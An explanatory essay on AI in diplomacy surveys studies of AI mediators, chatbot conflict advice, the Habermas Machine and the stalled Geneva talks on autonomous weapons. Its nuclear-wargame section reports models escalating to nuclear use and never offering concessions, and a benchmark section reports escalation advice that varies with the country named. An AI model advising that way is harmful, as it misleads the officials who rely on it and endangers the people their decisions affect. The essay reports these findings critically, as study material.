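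Some practitioners worry about what AI will do to their skills. A junior diplomat who always has AI summarise the other side's position, for example, may never learn to notice what that side is avoiding. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI Negotiation Forum* describes an online forum on AI and negotiation that the institute held in January 2026 with Frontline Associates, Harvard and several other organisations. The theme for the second meeting, in January 2027, is "From AI Adoption to Workflow Integration", which implies that many negotiators already use AI. The organisers are surveying practitioners about how AI affects their judgement and experience.

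The quality of the advice is easier to test. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) reported in July 2025 that all major language models were giving dangerous advice on conflict resolution. IFIT (2026) repeated the test a year later with the same six chatbots and three scenarios from its work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. The average score rose from 26.7 to 37.1 out of 100. ChatGPT scored highest with 47.0, followed by Claude with 42.0, while Gemini's score fell. The test covers only three scenarios and depends on IFIT's view of good advice. Giving the same scenarios to experienced human advisers would show how far behind the models are.

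AI did better at the narrower task of talking with people to prepare them for mediation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), people who prepared with an AI reported broadly similar gains in trust and confidence to people who prepared with a human mediator. The AI was also better at working out what people wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. The study covered one scenario and relied on what people reported soon afterwards, so the preparation may not have led to better settlements.

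### Drafting for Israelis and Palestinians

AI has helped draft joint statements during a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues, because the organisers expected mistrust to keep people out of a joint one. All three groups then held a final dialogue together.

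In each dialogue, participants anonymously answered questions and voted on some of each other's answers. An algorithm estimated how they would have voted on the rest. The organisers then looked for answers that every group supported, mainly by scoring each answer on its support in the group that liked it least. Suppose 95% of one group and 50% of another agree with one answer, while 70% of each group agree with a second. The first has the higher average, but the second ranks higher because its lowest support is 70% rather than 50%. This method also keeps a large group from outvoting a small one.

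GPT-4 combined the best-supported statements into clearer ones, keeping the participants' own words where it could. Human experts reviewed the new statements, and the participants voted again. At least 84% of the participants on each side supported every final statement, including five addressed to world leaders.

Konya and colleagues call this a case study rather than research, and they had little opportunity for controlled comparisons. The participants were already working for peace and could not make commitments for any government. The process also looked for existing agreement between the groups, whereas a peace treaty has to settle their disagreements.

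The United Nations has used the same dialogue platform, Remesh, to learn what people want while its diplomats negotiate. According to Konya and colleagues, the UN has held more than 60 of these dialogues since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. The UN envoy Stephanie Williams used them during ceasefire negotiations in Libya.

### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion. One language model then drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank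 them, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. The counting rule keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

The group then ranks several of the machine's statements, and its members write private criticisms of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group votes again. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay by the system's developers, says the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

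To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues made one person in each of 75 six-person groups a mediator, with training and a bonus for each statement that won. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and they had no chance to revise their statements, so the comparison covered only first drafts.

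In three larger groups of participants, people preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one between 64% and 68% of the time. The first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, matching the average size of the minority. That weight rose to about 36% in the statements revised after the criticisms.

People's own views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Views did not converge in this way when people only read each other's opinions. But they converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from having any mediator. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 British people, although opinions on Brexit did not move. The same team ran this assembly, so it is weaker confirmation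 than an independent replication would be.

According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding the choices behind its design. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, so hiding who wrote them, or falsely telling some groups that a person did, would help to test this explanation. But in an experiment described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it.

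Others object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to go on disagreeing. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly.

A greater difficulty for diplomacy is that these participants had little reason to lie. Endorsing a statement about the voting age did not commit them to any action, but a government that endorses a border may have to withdraw its troops. It would therefore have a reason to exaggerate its position to the machine. Exaggeration is less useful because the machine uses rankings rather than strength of feeling, but a government could still rank an acceptable compromise last in the hope of getting a better one.

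### Mediating an angry dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediation in a dispute where each side wanted something from the other. In the scenario, a buyer says an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each posts a bad review of the other. GPT-4o played the buyer and 164 people played sellers. Some sellers had no mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had an AI mediator that used GPT-5 to write its messages.

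Both sides could gain by trading concessions. The buyer gave 57 of its 100 points to a full refund and 14 to keeping its bad review online. On average, sellers gave about 39 points to refusing the refund, 30 to getting the review removed and 15 to an apology. Suppose the likely deal has no refund, no apology and the review still online. If the buyer instead deletes the review and apologises in return for a full refund, an average seller gives up about 39 points and gains 45, while the buyer gives up 14 and gains 57.

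The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI stepped in, although another AI scored their emotions, and its scores matched people's only moderately. The AI seemed to produce larger joint gains than the human mediators when the two sides had different priorities, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

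None of this clearly led to more settlements. Talks failed in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers also showed the mediators how much each side valued every issue, which is information a state would hesitate to give a mediator.

Professional mediators might do much better than the study's untrained ones. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals, who said they had to improvise and to lead people over whom they had no authority. What they did often differed from their formal training. Hale and Gratch's human and AI mediators worked from a short list of reasons to step in, such as personal attacks or a deadlock, but an experienced mediator may know when to ignore such a list.

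### Models in command of nuclear weapons

Simulations can let models make decisions that governments have not entrusted to them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and the other side could not tell that this was an accident.

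| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The win counts exclude three games in which a model played itself. Tactical use means using nuclear weapons on a limited scale. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, though it had chosen extreme actions beforehand. In one of them, it held back for most of the crisis, then chose a broad nuclear campaign just before the deadline, and the program escalated that campaign to all-out war.

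The most worrying result for diplomacy is that, in more than 300 turns, no model used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of their choices. Threats led to further escalation more often than they made the other side comply.

The rules may explain much of this. Every game had a winner, so a concession could bring a model closer to losing without securing a worthwhile peace. The models also played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them a risk-taker. A model playing such a leader may be continuing a familiar story about nuclear brinkmanship, and it might not choose the same actions if the missiles were real. The sample is also small, with six games for each pair of different models. Because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios,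 Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

Earlier research suggests that models may escalate more than people do. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that most of the models it tested rarely calmed tensions, even in neutral scenarios. This may be because the models learned from scholarly writing, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they end. In other simulations, AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

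These results are relevant to real crises even though the models were playing a role, because a minister who asks an AI for advice also gives it a written description of two hostile states and a choice of actions. If the AI rules out concessions in the game, it may also leave them out of its advice. Shulman's hope that honest AI advisers would steer leaders away from disaster depends on those advisers being willing to consider concessions. Payne could test whether the models are unwilling to do so by running the same crises with human teams, and by adding a possible settlement that leaves both states better off than a narrow victory would.

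### Advice that changes with the flag

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested models' advice more directly. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each offered two or three possible responses, such as using force, threatening it or doing neither. The researchers varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models.

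Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A British and a Russian diplomat could therefore get different advice from the same model about the same dispute.

Jensen and colleagues stress that their questions have no correct answers. Recommending a blockade may be reckless, or it may be right because a weaker response would invite an attack. The benchmark also records only a single choice, so it can't show whether a model would keep escalating as a crisis developed. Differences between countries are harder to excuse when the scenario is otherwise identical, although a blockade could reasonably be expected to have different consequences depending on which country imposes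 it. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may not share their biases. But a ministry could easily test its own system by swapping the countries' names before relying on the answer.

### Winning approval at home

Even excellent advice may not lead to an agreement that a government can keep. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and, at the same time, with their own parliaments, parties and interest groups. He used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would win approval at home. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

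Suppose two countries are dividing $100 of gains from a trade agreement. The first country's parliament will approve any deal that gives the country at least $40, and the second's will approve any deal that gives it at least $45. The first country can therefore get anything from $40 to $55. If its parliament insists on at least $52, its envoy can truthfully refuse anything less and will get between $52 and $55 from any deal. But if the parliament insists on $56, no deal is possible. A stricter parliament can help an envoy win more, but it also makes failure more likely, and every envoy has a reason to exaggerate how strict their parliament is.

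*Negotiating an Age of Conquest* (Brewer, 2026) shows how domestic politics can limit what the United States can negotiate. Brewer argues that Americans have sometimes treated talking to adversaries as weakness and looked down on the resulting deals as less than they could have won by force. Brewer wants the government to build up its negotiating expertise and adopt modern tools for testing strategies, but says success will also require political room to negotiate.

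AI could help negotiators estimate what each side's public and parliament might accept. It could study speeches and past votes to estimate whether a parliament would reject a deal, which would make it harder for envoys to bluff about this. Online dialogues like the UN's could show a government which parts of a draft its citizens object to. These estimates would still be uncertain, because legislators bluff too and may change their minds if a treaty becomes unpopular.

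AI could also check a draft against an envoy's instructions within seconds and point out every clause that goes beyond them. The envoy could then ask the ministry for permission the same day instead of discovering the problem after the talks. But ministry officials would still have to decide whether to change the instructions, which may take weeks if two departments disagree.

Trust is harder to speed up. In the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, AI could help people take part in their own languages, but the organisers also needed a local partner that participants knew and a process that neither side could manipulate. An AI system supplied by one of the governments would start with less trust. Accountability is also a problem. An AI can keep a complete record of why it recommended a concession, which most human advisers do not do. Yet if the concession turns out badly, voters can remove the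 minister who agreed to it but not the AI. This is a good reason for the minister to keep the final decision, even if the AI becomes the better negotiator.

### Could better bargaining have saved the Geneva talks?

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control, show how little a negotiator's skill may achieve when any one country can block an agreement. In November 2026, a week-long conference in Geneva ended without the binding rules that Secretary-General António Guterres and many countries wanted. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a set of rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The talks took place under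 a convention that 128 countries have ratified, and its members decide by consensus.

Better bargaining might have helped if the countries had overlooked a possible deal. Brewer gives an example from 1782, when negotiations to end the American War of Independence had stalled over borders. American and British negotiators then began direct secret talks and considered their longer-term interests. Britain gave up a great deal of territory and gained the prospect of a valuable trading partner. An AI that could search thousands of possible deals might find a similar one, in which the military powers accept limits on autonomous weapons in return for something else they want.

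Suppose a military power would lose 10 points by giving up these weapons and gain 4 from its rivals doing the same. It would be 6 points worse off under the treaty, so it votes no. If 40 other countries would gain 1 point each, they could together offer the military power 7 points to change its vote and still keep 33. But each of the 40 would prefer that the others provide the points. The military power may also doubt that its rivals would obey, since a software update could turn a drone that needs a human operator into one that does not. If it can't count on the 4 points, it would need just over 10 points to vote yes, instead of just over 6. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, and finding a clever package of offers would not solve it without a way to inspect the weapons.

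An AI skilled at drafting might have produced much the same result. A system that looks for wording every country will accept would probably choose something vague, and "elaborate" lets supporters hope for a treaty without committing opponents to one. Countries that want firm rules could instead leave the consensus process and write a treaty among themselves, but human diplomats don't need an AI to discover that option. Supporters of a ban on landmines used it in 1997, though the United States and Russia never joined their treaty.

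Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said after the talks that "diplomats are very slow". AI could produce drafts faster, but these countries have been discussing autonomous weapons for well over a decade, so slow drafting is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An AI mediator might have helped more by asking the United States and Russia, in confidence, whether they would accept any binding limit and what they would want in return. They would have to trust the mediator enough to answer honestly. If no offer would have been enough, a better negotiator could only have helped the other countries find that out sooner.
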